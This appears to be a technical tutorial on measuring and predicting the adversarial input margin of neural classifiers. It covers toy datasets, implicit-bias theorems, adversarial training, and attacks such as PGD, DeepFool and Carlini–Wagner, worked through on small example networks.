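A Gaussian cluster is a set of points scattered around a centre by normally distributed noise. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023), Frei, Vardi and colleagues use k centres in d dimensions, each at distance √d from the origin and nearly perpendicular to the others. Each centre has one of two labels. To draw a data point, they pick a centre at random and add noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate. The experimenter can set the number of clusters, the dimension, the noise and how much the centres' directions overlap.

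If the centres are exactly perpendicular and the noise is negligible, centres with different labels are √(2d) apart, so the attainable margin is √(d/2), or about 0.71√d. Frei and colleagues construct a network with one hidden neuron for each centre μ. The neuron has weights 4μ/d and bias −2, so it outputs 2 at its own centre and 0 at all the others. Its slope is 4/√d, so an input has to move √d/2 from the centre before the output falls to zero. This distance is 71% of the attainable margin. Frei and colleagues also prove that, with noise, almost every point withstands a change of √d/8 when d is large enough.

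Normal noise has no upper limit, so a point occasionally lands far from its centre, and the attainable margin holds only with high probability. To guarantee a margin, an experimenter can redraw any point whose noise is longer than some length t. If the centres are perpendicular, the attainable margin is then at least √(d/2) − t.

### Concentric shells

With two concentric spheres, the experimenter can set the dimension and the gap independently. To draw a point uniformly from a sphere, one generates a vector of independent standard normal numbers, divides it by its 2-norm and multiplies it by the radius. In the 2-norm, the best possible margin is half the gap, whatever the dimension, and the sphere halfway between the two achieves it.

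The attainable margin is smaller in the ∞-norm. A move of length 0.3 in the 2-norm, spread evenly over n inputs, changes each input by 0.3/√n. With 500 inputs, the separation in the ∞-norm is 0.0134, and the attainable margin is half that, 0.0067.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell define the decision axis as the set of inputs whose nearest data points include points from two different classes. For two concentric shells, the decision axis in the 2-norm is the sphere halfway between them. In the ∞-norm it has another shape, and with 500 input dimensions and radii of 1 and 1.3, it comes within 0.033 of the inner shell in 2-norm distance. A network that followed this boundary would have a 2-norm margin of at most 0.033, although 0.15 is attainable. They conclude that no single boundary is optimal in every norm. For these shells, that is true of the margins at individual points but not of the smallest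 margin, because the halfway sphere also achieves the best possible smallest margin in the ∞-norm, 0.0067.

*Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019) describes two variants that let the experimenter add dimensions the data doesn't use. One has circles of radius 1 and 3 in a plane, and the other has two flat squares 2 apart. The best possible margin in both is 1 in the 2-norm, however many dimensions are added. Training points on the squares form a grid with spacing √2, and the test points lie at the centres of the grid cells, as far from the training points as possible.

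### The argmax task

In the designs so far, only the data points have labels by construction. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) uses a task whose rule labels every input except ties. Each input has k blocks of p numbers between 0 and 1, one block for each class, and the correct class is the one whose block has the largest sum. After any change to the input, the experimenter can recompute the sums to check whether the true class has changed. An attack counts as successful only if the network's label changes and the true class does not.

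Suppose a point has three classes with one input each, at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The first class is the true one, and its lead over the second is 0.3. The shortest change that removes this lead lowers the first input by 0.15 and raises the second by 0.15, bringing both to 0.75. This change has length √(0.15² + 0.15²) ≈ 0.212 in the 2-norm and 0.15 in the ∞-norm. Removing the lead over the third class would require a change twice as long in either norm. The true class therefore cannot change within 0.212 in the 2-norm or 0.15 in the ∞-norm, and these are the point's attainable margins. For a lead of g between blocks of p inputs, the distances are g/√(2p) and g/(2p), provided no input has to go below 0 or above 1.

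Now suppose a network computes the logits x₁ − x₃/4, x₂ + x₃/4 and x₃, so that the third input wrongly affects the comparison between the first two classes. The first logit exceeds the second by 0.15, and their difference has weights (1, −1, −½), with length 1.5. By the formula for linear classifiers, the network's input margin is 0.15/1.5 = 0.1, less than half of the attainable margin. Recomputing the true class at the nearest boundary point, about (0.83, 0.67, 0.33), shows that the first class is still clearly correct there, so the network's error is real.

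Argmax data includes near-ties, so its separation and its smallest attainable margin are both practically zero. The experimenter must either compare the measured margin with the attainable margin separately for each point or discard points with a small lead. If every lead is at least 0.3, every point in a task with single-input classes has an attainable margin of at least 0.212.

The generator sets each input to zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise draws it uniformly between 0 and 1. Stevinson and colleagues also vary which inputs are active together. Inputs may be independent, coupled in pairs from two classes, or follow a cyclic pattern where neighbouring classes tend to be active together. The network has a hidden layer of m neurons, usually fewer than the k classes. Changing m while keeping k/m fixed separates the effect of crowding from that of network size.

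### Changing one setting at a time

Each setting should change on its own, but some of them also move the attainable margin, which the experimenter then has to recalculate.

| Setting | How to change it | Effect on the attainable margin |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | Move the two points or the two shells apart | Grows in proportion |
| Dimension | Add inputs | In the 2-norm, none for shells; grows as √d for clusters |
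| Noise | Increase σ in the clusters | Shrinks as the clusters spread |
| Sample size | Draw more training points | None |
| Feature correlation | Make argmax inputs active together | Same formula, but typical leads change |
| Sparsity | Set more argmax inputs to zero | Same formula, but leads and ties change |

Sample size doesn't change the best possible margin, but a small sample can prevent every training method from getting near it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that for any dataset size, there is a family of tasks that each have a classifier with 100% robust accuracy, but on which every learning algorithm has an average robust accuracy below 51%. Ordinary accuracy is still achievable on these tasks, since a learning algorithm can find a linear classifier with 100% ordinary accuracy from the sample. We can't judge a network by a low margin on such a task,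 because no method could have done well with so little data.

The effect of dimension also depends on sample size. For linear classifiers on separated data, *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* proves that any learning algorithm has a robust error of at least a constant times d/n on the hardest task it considers, where d is the dimension and n is the number of training points. Ordinary accuracy has no such dependence on d. If an experimenter doubles the dimension and keeps the sample fixed, the margin may fall because the data has become too sparse, rather than because of the dimension itself. Repeating the run with twice as many points helps to separate these explanations.

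### How a design goes wrong

Running the best classifier through the same evaluation as the trained network is a quick way to catch several mistakes. The experimenter knows this classifier by construction (for example, the halfway sphere or the largest block sum), and its robust accuracy should be 100% at every ε below the smallest attainable margin.

A common mistake is to rescale the inputs between runs. Kim and colleagues show that multiplying all the data by c and dividing the first layer's weights by c multiplies every margin by c without making the problem easier or harder. Many training scripts rescale each input coordinate to a standard deviation of 1. For the 500-dimensional spheres, this multiplies all distances by about 19, so the attainable margin rises from 0.15 to 2.9, and an ε of 0.1 falls from two-thirds of the attainable margin to about 3% of it. The mistake shows up as margins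 that change between runs while their ratio to half the separation stays the same. If the script stretches some coordinates more than others, the spheres become ellipsoids, and the experimenter has to recalculate the separation.

If ε is too large, the true labels change inside the ball. In the argmax example, an attack with ε = 0.25 in the 2-norm can make the second class the correct one, and any network that follows the change, including the known best classifier, would appear to fail. Training at such an ε also teaches the network wrong labels. Kienitz and colleagues added averaged images to the CIFAR-10 training set, each with the label of its original image. Each average lay closer to its original than half the distance from that original to its nearest neighbour of another class. Accuracy fell on the test images but not on the training images.

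A shortcut feature lets the network separate the classes without learning what the experimenter intended. It can be a programming error, such as a spare input that is always 0 for one class and 0.01 for the other. It can also follow from the task's design. Frei and colleagues note that a single linear classifier, whose weights are the sum of one class's cluster centres minus the sum of the other's, labels almost all of their data correctly. With perpendicular centres and negligible noise, this classifier's margin is √(d/k), which for 50 clusters is a fifth of the attainable margin. A task has a shortcut if a linear model succeeds where a curved boundary was meant to be necessary, or if accuracy stays above chance after the experimenter shuffles the intended features between the classes.

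Some inputs may have no true label. A point at radius 1.15 or radius 2 belongs to neither sphere, so whether a network misclassifies it depends on how the experimenter defines its label. Gilmer and colleagues avoided this by rescaling each attacked point back to its original radius, which keeps it on its own sphere. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell instead extend each class's label to every input within ε of that class, which is consistent as long as ε is below the attainable margin. In the argmax task, ties leave some inputs without a label. With seven single-input classes and a sparsity of 0.9, about 48% of the generated points are zero everywhere and have no largest block. Until the experimenter discards those points, accuracy stays well below 100% for every model, including the known best one.

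Finally, the dimension can be too low for the effect to appear. Gilmer and colleagues found no errors on the spheres in two dimensions, and their attack found none in any dimension they tried below 100, although they note that this doesn't prove there were none. An experimenter who had stopped at 50 dimensions might have concluded that networks solve the task. When this happens, every model does equally well, and the remedy is to keep raising the dimension. Theorems can require far more dimensions than an experiment has. With σ = 1 and two perpendicular centres, the conditions that Frei and colleagues assume hold only above about 1.4 million dimensions, whereas with σ = 1/√d they allow 26 clusters in 10,000 dimensions. A small experiment with σ = 1 that fails to show their effect therefore doesn't contradict the theorem.

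## Training the model and predicting the margin it will reach

Many settings of the weights fit the training data, and gradient descent tends to reach particular ones, a tendency known as implicit bias. For some toy tasks, theorems about implicit bias predict how far a trained network's margin will fall below the attainable margin.

### The margin that gradient descent favours

The main theorem covers networks with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and a single output N(x) whose sign is the predicted label. The product yN(x) serves as the logit margin. The loss on each point is either the exponential loss e^(−yN(x)) or the logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−yN(x))), which is the two-class case of the softmax loss. The network must be homogeneous, as the parameter-space margin requires. A two-layer ReLU network is homogeneous even if its hidden neurons have biases, as long as the output has none.

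The theorem concerns gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If the loss becomes low enough to guarantee that every training point has the correct label, it then tends to zero and the weight vector θ grows without limit, so only the direction of θ can converge. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional Convergence and Alignment in Deep Learning*, proved that the direction does converge. Lyu and Li proved that any limit of this direction is a stationary point of the following problem.

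minimise ½‖θ‖², subject to yN(x) ≥ 1 at every training point

The shortest weights that give every point a logit margin of at least 1 also have the largest logit margin for their length, so finding them maximises the parameter-space margin.

A stationary point (also called a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker or KKT point) satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum. At such a point, the weights are a sum of the gradients of yN(x) at the training points, with nonnegative coefficients that are zero wherever yN(x) is above 1. Only the points with the smallest logit margin can therefore contribute to the sum, like the support vectors in a support vector machine. A stationary point is not necessarily the best solution, or even the best one nearby.

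*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to networks that are only approximately homogeneous, including those with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The extended result applies only after training reaches a lower loss, and how low depends on how far the network departs from homogeneity.

### Why the input margin can be smaller

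For a linear classifier without a bias, the parameter-space margin equals the smallest 2-norm input margin, so maximising one maximises the other. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) gives an example of a network with only one hidden layer where maximising the parameter-space margin does not maximise the smallest input margin.

With 100 inputs, the example has 100 data points. Point i has the value 10 in input i and 0 everywhere else, and each class has half of the points. Two networks each use one hidden neuron per data point, with an output weight of +1 or −1 matching the point's label. Neuron j computes ReLU(xⱼ/5 − 1) in the first network and ReLU(xⱼ/10) in the second. Both networks output exactly +1 or −1 at every data point.

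| | ReLU(xⱼ/5 − 1) | ReLU(xⱼ/10) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared length of the weights | 204 | 101 |
| Parameter-space margin | 0.0049 | **0.0099** |
| Input margin (2-norm) | **5** | 1.40 |

The attainable margin is 7.07. The second network has twice the parameter-space margin of the first, because it produces the same outputs with smaller weights and no biases, but its input margin is less than a third as large. To change the second network's label at a data point, an attacker lowers that point's own input by 0.196 and raises each of the 50 inputs of the other class by 0.196. Each change shifts the output by only 0.0196, but together they reduce it from 1 to 0. In the first network, the same changes to the inputs of the other class have no effect, because the neuron for each input stays off until that input passes 5. The biases that protect the first network add to the length of its weights,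 so maximising the parameter-space margin discourages them.

### Networks that average the clusters

The same thing happens with Gaussian clusters. Suppose there are k mutually perpendicular cluster centres of length √d, half of them in each class, with negligible noise. A network can separate the classes with two hidden neurons, one whose weights are the sum of the positive centres and one whose weights are the sum of the negative centres. The output is the first neuron minus the second.

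Dividing both neurons' outputs by d makes the first neuron output 1 and the second 0 at a positive centre. With d = 1000 and k = 20, an attacker can move the input from there by 1.58 away from each of the ten positive centres and by 1.58 towards each of the ten negative ones. Each move changes one neuron's output by 0.05, so together they bring both outputs to 0.5, which is the decision boundary. The 20 moves are perpendicular, so their combined length is 1.58 × √20 ≈ 7.1. In general, the margin of this averaging network is √(d/k), the same as for the linear shortcut on cluster data.

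Half the separation is √(d/2), or 22.4 here, so the averaging network achieves less than a third of the attainable margin. Adding clusters lowers this fraction, because each extra centre gives the attacker another direction that changes the output. A network with a separate neuron for each cluster, like the one Frei and colleagues constructed, has a margin of 15.8 on the same data.

Several theorems show that training leads to networks with the same weakness as the averaging network. Vardi and colleagues considered m training points that are themselves nearly perpendicular and have length √d. They proved that in every two-layer ReLU network at a stationary point of the margin problem, a change of length at most a constant times √(d/m) flips the label of every training point. The constant depends on how evenly the points are split between the classes. The change is always a multiple of the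 sum of the positive points minus the sum of the negative ones, so it depends only on the data. The same perturbation therefore works on every training point and on every network that gradient flow could reach.

The proof starts from the stationarity conditions, which make each neuron's weights a sum of the training points that activate it. Suppose we apply the change to a positive training point, where the output is exactly 1. The neurons with positive output weights do not become more active, and those with negative output weights together lower the output by at least 2, so it falls to −1 or below.

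The theorem holds for any width and any starting weights, but only for small datasets. If the points are exactly perpendicular, the number of points m can be at most (d + 1)/3, which is 333 in 1,000 dimensions. If the points are random, m can grow only about as fast as √d. Vardi and colleagues therefore trained networks on up to d^1.5 random points, about 31,600 for d = 1000. A single perturbation much shorter than √d still flipped every point whose logit margin was close to the smallest, and these points made up at least 92% of the data. Changing the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference. These experiments suggest that the limit on m comes from the proof technique, although nobody has shown this in general.

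The result also covers only points the network has trained on. Frei and colleagues removed this restriction by using clusters with noise and testing on fresh points. Their training set needs at least k(ln d)² examples, about 950 for 20 clusters in 1,000 dimensions. The trained network then classifies nearly all new points correctly, but a change of length proportional to √(d/k) flips the classification of nearly all of them. If those 20 clusters are perpendicular, the assumptions on noise hold only when its standard deviation in each coordinate is below about 0.0046.

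Both theorems describe the limit of infinitely long training, and neither gives the constant in front of the square root. They therefore predict how the margin changes with d and k, but not its value of 7.1. To predict that value, we need to know which network training finds. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, proved that gradient descent with ordinary finite steps finds the averaging network. After a finite number of steps, each hidden neuron's weights are close to a multiple of the sum of all the centres in one class.

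This more precise result also assumes that the centres are exactly perpendicular, the output weights stay fixed, and the starting weights and step size are very small. The dimension must grow at least as fast as k¹⁰, which for 10 clusters means ten billion inputs, up to a constant factor. In practice, averaging appears at much lower dimensions. Li and colleagues trained a network of 10 hidden neurons on 10 clusters in 3,072 dimensions, and each neuron was about equally aligned with all five centres of its class. An experimenter can use √(d/k) as a prediction for clusters of this kind, then check it by comparing the trained weights with the cluster centres.

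### Input dimensions that the data doesn't use

Adding unused input dimensions leaves the attainable 2-norm margin unchanged, but it can reduce the margin that training reaches. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, studied data that occupies only d − ℓ of the d input dimensions. They trained only the first layer of a network without biases.

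Each gradient step adds a combination of training inputs to a neuron's weights. These inputs are zero in the unused dimensions, so the weights there keep their random starting values however long training lasts. If half the neurons are active at a data point and nine-tenths of the dimensions are unused, the output almost certainly has a slope of at least 0.47 in the unused directions. An attacker can follow this slope without moving the input closer to the other class.

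A steep slope at one point doesn't prove that the label changes nearby, so Melamed and colleagues constructed a perturbation that flips the label. Its length is at most 8√2 · |N(x)| · (m/a) · √(d/ℓ), where m is the number of hidden neurons and a is the number of active neurons whose output weights oppose the predicted label. If these are a quarter of all neurons and nine-tenths of the dimensions are unused, the bound is about 48 times the network's output, so it is informative only when typical inputs are much longer than that. The proof also requires ℓ, the number of unused dimensions, to be much larger than m, in the thousands even for ten hidden neurons. Unlike the cluster theorems, the result does not depend on how the points are arranged within the dimensions they use.

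Two changes to training reduce the problem. If the starting weights have a variance of about 1/d² instead of the usual 1/d, the slope in the unused directions is at most 1/√d. A penalty on the squared length of the weights shrinks their unused part at every step. Melamed and colleagues tested smaller starting weights in the first layer of a three-layer network, on points from a sphere occupying 28 of 784 dimensions. The network became harder to attack overall, but the change had almost no effect on attacks that stayed within the 28 dimensions. Small starting weights also don't prevent averaging, because Li and colleagues assume them in their theorem about it.

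### Making training separate the clusters

Training can find a robust network on the same clusters if the labels or the activation function change. Li and colleagues labelled each training point with its cluster instead of its class, and trained a network with k outputs. To recover the original two-class label, they summed the probabilities of the positive clusters and subtracted those of the negative ones. They proved that each neuron then aligns with a single centre and that the network withstands input changes of size proportional to √d, the best possible rate.

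This result depends on gradient descent finding the more robust solution, as well as on the finer labels. Li and colleagues also constructed a network that labels almost every cluster correctly but still fails at a distance proportional to √(d/k). In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks trained on all ten classes were more robust on a two-class version of the task than networks trained directly on the two classes.

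Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, kept the two labels and changed the activation. Their polynomial ReLU raises the neuron's usual output to a power p and divides by a power of the weights' length:

ReLU(w·x)ᵖ / ‖w‖ᵖ⁻¹

With p = 1 this is the ordinary ReLU. A higher p reduces the response to inputs that point in a different direction from w.

The effect on training is easiest to see early on, while the weights are still tiny. Each neuron then turns towards a weighted sum of the training points that activate it, with weights proportional to the (p − 1)th power of the cosine between w and each point. Suppose a neuron has cosines of 0.8 and 0.6 with two centres of the same class:

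- With p = 1, both centres get equal weight, so the neuron turns towards their average.
- With p = 2, the weights are 0.8 and 0.6, which is the direction the neuron already has, so it doesn't turn.
- With p = 3, the weights are 0.64 and 0.36, so the neuron turns towards the closer centre.

For cluster centres of length 1, the averaging network fails at a distance of about 1/√k, where k is the number of clusters. With 10 clusters, this limit is 0.32. A polynomial ReLU network with p of at least 2 and neurons aligned with single centres withstands changes of up to about 0.71, half the distance between centres.

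Min and Vidal proved these distances for the two idealised networks, but only conjectured that training finds those networks. Their experiment used 10 clusters in 1,000 dimensions and very small starting weights. With p = 1 the important neurons learned only the two class averages, and with p = 3 they learned all 10 centres. Li and colleagues later proved the conjecture for the ordinary ReLU in a slightly different setting. For the polynomial ReLU, *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* reports that Min and Vidal's *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (2025) supplies a proof. The proof covers gradient flow on mixtures of Gaussian clusters with perpendicular centres of length 1.

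The polynomial ReLU network is still homogeneous, so the theorem on the parameter-space margin isn't enough to predict fragility. The prediction must also account for the data and the activation.

### How long the best margin takes

Even when training tends towards the best possible boundary, it may take too long to get there. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* proves this for the two training points at −1 and +1 and the network

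N(x) = ReLU(w₁x + b₁) − ReLU(w₂x + b₂)

Under gradient flow, once the network classifies both points correctly, the weights converge in direction to a network whose boundary is at 0, which gives the attainable margin of 1. Ordinary gradient descent has the same limit, but for almost all starting weights the gap to the best margin shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the number of steps. Halving a small gap therefore requires squaring the number of steps, since ln(t²) = 2 ln t.

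The reason is visible in the formula for the boundary:

x* = (b₂ − b₁) / (w₁ − w₂)

Each neuron eventually responds to only one of the two points. As the loss falls, the gradients become exponentially small, so the denominator grows only like ln t. The numerator doesn't shrink to zero, and if the biases start at zero, it tends to half the sum of the two starting weights. A boundary away from 0 therefore moves back toward it only as fast as the weights grow.

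The table applies the paper's update rules to starting weights of 2.8 and −0.3, with zero biases and a step size of 0.05.

| Steps | Boundary | Input margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 10,000 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| 10⁶ | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 10¹² | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The network starts with the best possible margin, because zero biases put the boundary at 0. Training then moves the boundary away from 0 and takes far longer to bring it back. How far it moves depends on the starting weights, so different random seeds give different margins after the same number of steps. Of the 10,000 random starts in the paper's experiment, 2,368 reached a small loss, and in more than 10% of these the numerator settled at 1 or more. With a numerator of 1, coming within 0.01 of the best margin would take more than 10⁴⁰ steps.

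A low measured margin can therefore mean that training stopped early, not that the model was approaching a poor boundary. Vardi and colleagues got closer to the limit in their cluster experiments by multiplying the step size by 1.1 every 100 steps and training until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰. The larger steps compensate for gradients that shrink as the loss falls. For linear models, some methods that adjust the step size according to the loss provably reach the best margin much faster, but in a ReLU network an oversized step can make a neuron permanently inactive.

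### The optimiser changes which margin grows

So far the length of the weights has meant their 2-norm, which is the right choice for gradient descent. Most large models are trained with other optimisers. Adam divides each weight's average recent gradient by the gradient's typical size, so all the weights move by similar amounts. Muon, a newer method, adjusts the update to each weight matrix as a whole so that it is equally strong in all directions.

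Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved that Adam and Muon tend towards stationary points of different margin problems. Adam's problem uses the ∞-norm of the weights instead of the 2-norm, and Muon's uses the largest spectral norm of any weight matrix. The proofs assume that the step size decays, the direction of the weights converges, and the activation is smooth, which excludes the ordinary ReLU. When they trained two-layer networks to tell odd from even MNIST digits, each type of optimiser achieved the largest margin in its own norm, with both ReLU and a smooth activation.

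These are norms of the weights. In a linear model, Adam favours robustness to 1-norm changes in the input, not ∞-norm changes, because the ∞-norm of the weights is dual to the 1-norm of the input. For example, suppose a linear classifier with no bias is trained on one point at (2, 1) and another, of the other class, at (−2, −1). Gradient descent tends towards weights proportional to (2, 1), and Adam towards weights proportional to (1, 1).

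| Input margin in the | Gradient descent | Adam | Attainable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-norm | 2.5 | **3** | 3 |
| 2-norm | **2.24** | 2.12 | 2.24 |
| ∞-norm | **1.67** | 1.5 | 2 |

Adam does worse than gradient descent in the ∞-norm here. Networks with hidden layers have no such simple link between the two kinds of norm, and Gronich and Vardi leave the effect on adversarial robustness open. An experimenter who switches from gradient descent to Adam should therefore measure the input margin again.

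### Training for the input margin directly

Adversarial training puts the distance to the boundary into the training objective. It replaces the loss at each training point with the highest loss in the ball around that point:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y) ]

Adversarial training is a min-max problem. At each step, an attack searches for the change δ to the input that raises the loss most, and gradient descent then adjusts the weights to lower the loss at the altered input. In a neural network, the attack only approximates the inner maximum.

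On the 20 clusters in 1,000 dimensions, adversarial training with ε = 15 would penalise the averaging network heavily, because its margin is 7.1 and a perfect attack would succeed on every training point. The network with one neuron per cluster would withstand the attack, but this doesn't show that gradient descent would find that network.

The experimenter has to choose ε in advance, and one value may not suit every point. Ding and colleagues showed that if ε is smaller than a point's input margin, adversarial training increases only a lower bound on that margin. If ε is larger, it increases only an upper bound. Their alternative, max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, uses each point's own margin d(x) as the radius. It minimises

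the sum of max(0, d_max − d(x)) over correctly classified points, plus β times the ordinary loss on misclassified points

Here d_max is the distance beyond which a larger margin earns no further reward, and β balances the two parts.

It's hard to see at first how gradient descent could increase d(x), which is itself the result of a search. Ding and colleagues proved that lowering the loss at the nearest boundary point, with a suitable step size, increases the margin. That point then gets the correct label, so the boundary has to move further away. The method repeats three steps:

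1. Run an attack of a fixed size on each correctly classified training point, then search along the line from the point through the attacked input to find where the label changes.
2. If the distance to that place is below d_max, lower the loss there.
3. For misclassified points, lower the loss at the original input.

In the two-point task, suppose the boundary has moved to 0.2. The point at +1 has a margin of 0.8 and the point at −1 has a margin of 1.2. With d_max = 1, only the first point contributes, and lowering its loss at 0.2 pushes the boundary back towards 0. Half the distance between the points is a natural value for d_max in a toy task, but an experimenter working with photographs would have to guess the value. The attack in the first step may miss the nearest error, so even this method increases an estimate of the margin, not necessarily the true margin.

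Ding and colleagues found that MMA-trained models had higher average robust accuracy over a range of ε on MNIST and CIFAR-10 than models adversarially trained with one fixed ε. They also matched the best adversarially trained models without needing a carefully chosen ε.

In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) tracked margins during training on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. During ordinary training, the decision boundary moved closer to the images, even late in training when error rates were already low. Adversarial training appeared to prevent this. The two-neuron network also loses margin at first and recovers it very slowly, so a decline during an ordinary training run doesn't show what the margin would be if training continued indefinitely. Measuring the margin at several stages at least shows whether it is still changing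 when training stops.

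## Finding an upper bound: searching for the nearest misclassified input

An attack gives only an upper bound on the input margin, and how close the bound is to the true margin depends on how the attack searches.

A fixed-radius attack searches for an error within a chosen distance ε and reports whether it found one. A minimum-norm attack returns the distance to the closest error it can find. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, recommend minimum-norm attacks because the distances can be used to estimate robust accuracy at every ε. The resulting curve is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

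### A network with two neurons

The searches are easiest to compare on a network that we can solve by hand:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The network predicts the positive class wherever f is above 0. At the point (0, 0.1), only the first neuron is on and f is 0.9, so the prediction is positive. Suppose this is the correct label.

Where x₁ is larger than |x₂|, both neurons are on, so the x₂ terms cancel and f = 1 − 2x₁. The decision boundary there is the vertical segment x₁ = 0.5, from x₂ = −0.5 to x₂ = 0.5. Above the segment, the boundary continues along the line x₁ + x₂ = 1, and below it along x₁ − x₂ = 1. The nearest boundary point to (0, 0.1) is (0.5, 0.1), so the input margin is 0.5 in the 2-norm.

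### One gradient step

The fast gradient sign method takes a single step designed for the ∞-norm. In the 2-norm, the step follows the gradient itself.

At (0, 0.1), f falls at the same rate in x₁ and x₂, so the step goes diagonally up and to the right. The formula for linear classifiers gives a distance of 0.9/√2 ≈ 0.636, and a step of that length ends exactly on the boundary, at (0.45, 0.55), because the second neuron stays off all the way. But the path straight to the right is shorter, because the second neuron turns on at x₁ = 0.1 and f then falls twice as fast in x₁.

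The 2-norm estimate is therefore 27% too large. In the ∞-norm, the same step has length 0.45, which is the true margin. An attack on a single point can thus give the exact margin in one norm and a poor estimate in another.

The fast gradient sign method takes very little compute because it uses only one step, and *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) still uses it to bound the distance to the decision boundary.

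### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single step with many small ones and never leaves the ball of radius ε:

1. Start at the data point, or at a random point in the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and move a distance α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If the result is outside the ball, project it back to the nearest point inside. In the ∞-norm, this means limiting the change in each coordinate to ε. In the 2-norm, it means shortening the whole change to length ε.
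4. Repeat for a fixed number of steps, and report an error if the label changes.

The number of steps times α has to be larger than ε, or a search that starts at the data point can't reach the edge of the ball. A search with restarts repeats the procedure from several random points, and the experimenter counts the data point as robust only if no run finds a misclassified input.

The two-neuron network shows why restarts matter. With ε = 0.55 in the 2-norm, the ball around (0, 0.1) contains errors just beyond (0.5, 0.1). PGD from the data point moves up the diagonal and stops at the edge of the ball, at (0.39, 0.49), where f is still 0.12. More steps don't help, because no small move within the ball lowers f further. A random start below the line x₁ = x₂ leads to the error, and about 42% of the ball lies below that line. The probability that ten random starts all miss the error is therefore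 less than 1 in 200.

Restarts don't always work this well. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, compared the errors an attack found on a small MNIST network with the true nearest errors. Where the attack did badly, the gradient had often pointed away from the nearest error at first. Taking random steps before the search made little difference. A small step towards the true nearest error fixed the problem, but that requires already knowing where the error is.

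### Estimating a distance

PGD can also estimate a distance. Gilmer and colleagues took small steps and stopped at the first error. Another option is bisection, which runs a fixed-radius attack at several values of ε, lowering ε after each success and raising it after each failure. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) used bisection to estimate distances for 388 Fashion-MNIST images. If the attack misses an error that exists within ε, the search moves to larger values and overestimates the distance.

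DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, introduced, looks for a short path directly. It treats the network as linear at the current input and moves to the nearest boundary point of that linear approximation. For a two-class score f, the step is

−f(x) ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖²

If the label hasn't changed, DeepFool computes a new gradient and repeats the step. With more than two classes, each step moves towards the class whose approximate boundary is closest. The search often ends exactly on the boundary, so the method lengthens the total change by 2% to cross it. On the two-neuron network, it reaches the boundary in one step and returns 0.649. Because the method stops when it reaches the boundary, it takes no further steps that could correct the direction.

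Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that DeepFool is not guaranteed to find the smallest change. On a small convolutional network for MNIST, its changes averaged 0.20 times the length of the image, compared with 0.25 for the original method of Szegedy and colleagues and 1.0 for the fast gradient sign method. The last figure is somewhat unfair to the fast gradient sign method, because it comes from using a single ε large enough to make the network misclassify 90% of the images, and because the lengths are in the 2-norm, while the method is designed for the ∞-norm.

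The Carlini–Wagner attack puts distance and misclassification into one objective. For a target class t, it minimises

‖δ‖² + c · max(largest logit of any other class − logit of t, 0)

The second term is zero once t has the largest logit. The constant c sets the weight given to causing an error relative to keeping the change short. For the two-neuron network, the objective becomes ‖δ‖² + c · max(f(x + δ), 0). With c = 0.5, gradient descent from (0, 0.1) settles at (0.25, 0.35), where f is 0.4, so it finds no misclassified input. With c = 2 it reaches the boundary, but at (0.45, 0.55) again. The experimenter therefore has to try several values of c and keep the shortest successful change.

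Once any attack has found an error, bisection along the line back to the data point can find a closer one. Suppose an attack with ε = 1 has found the error at (0.71, 0.81). The midpoint of the line is still classified as positive, so the label changes in the outer half. The midpoint of that half is an error, so the label changes closer to the data point than that. Ten halvings locate the boundary to within 0.001, at a distance of 0.636. This is only the distance along that line, and bisection from a different error, at (1, 0.1), gives the correct minimum of 0.5.

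Some attacks combine bisection with movement along the boundary. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes two that need only the predicted label, Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump. HopSkipJump samples inputs near the boundary to estimate the direction perpendicular to it, takes a step, and bisects again. A search along the boundary from (0.45, 0.55) has to pass the corner at (0.5, 0.5) before its distance from the data point falls towards 0.5. The corner is 0.640 from the data point, slightly farther than the start of the search, so a search that accepts only improvements and takes very small steps would never pass it.

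| Search | Question it answers | Result from (0, 0.1) in the 2-norm |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | Is there an error within ε? | Finds one only if ε is at least 0.636 |
| PGD from the data point | Is there an error within ε? | Finds one only if ε is at least 0.636 |
| PGD from random starts | Is there an error within ε? | At ε = 0.55, about 42% of starts find one |
| DeepFool | How far is the error? | 0.649 |
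| Carlini–Wagner | How far is the error? | 0.636 if c is large enough |
| Bisection from a known error | How far is the error? | 0.636 or 0.5, depending on the error |

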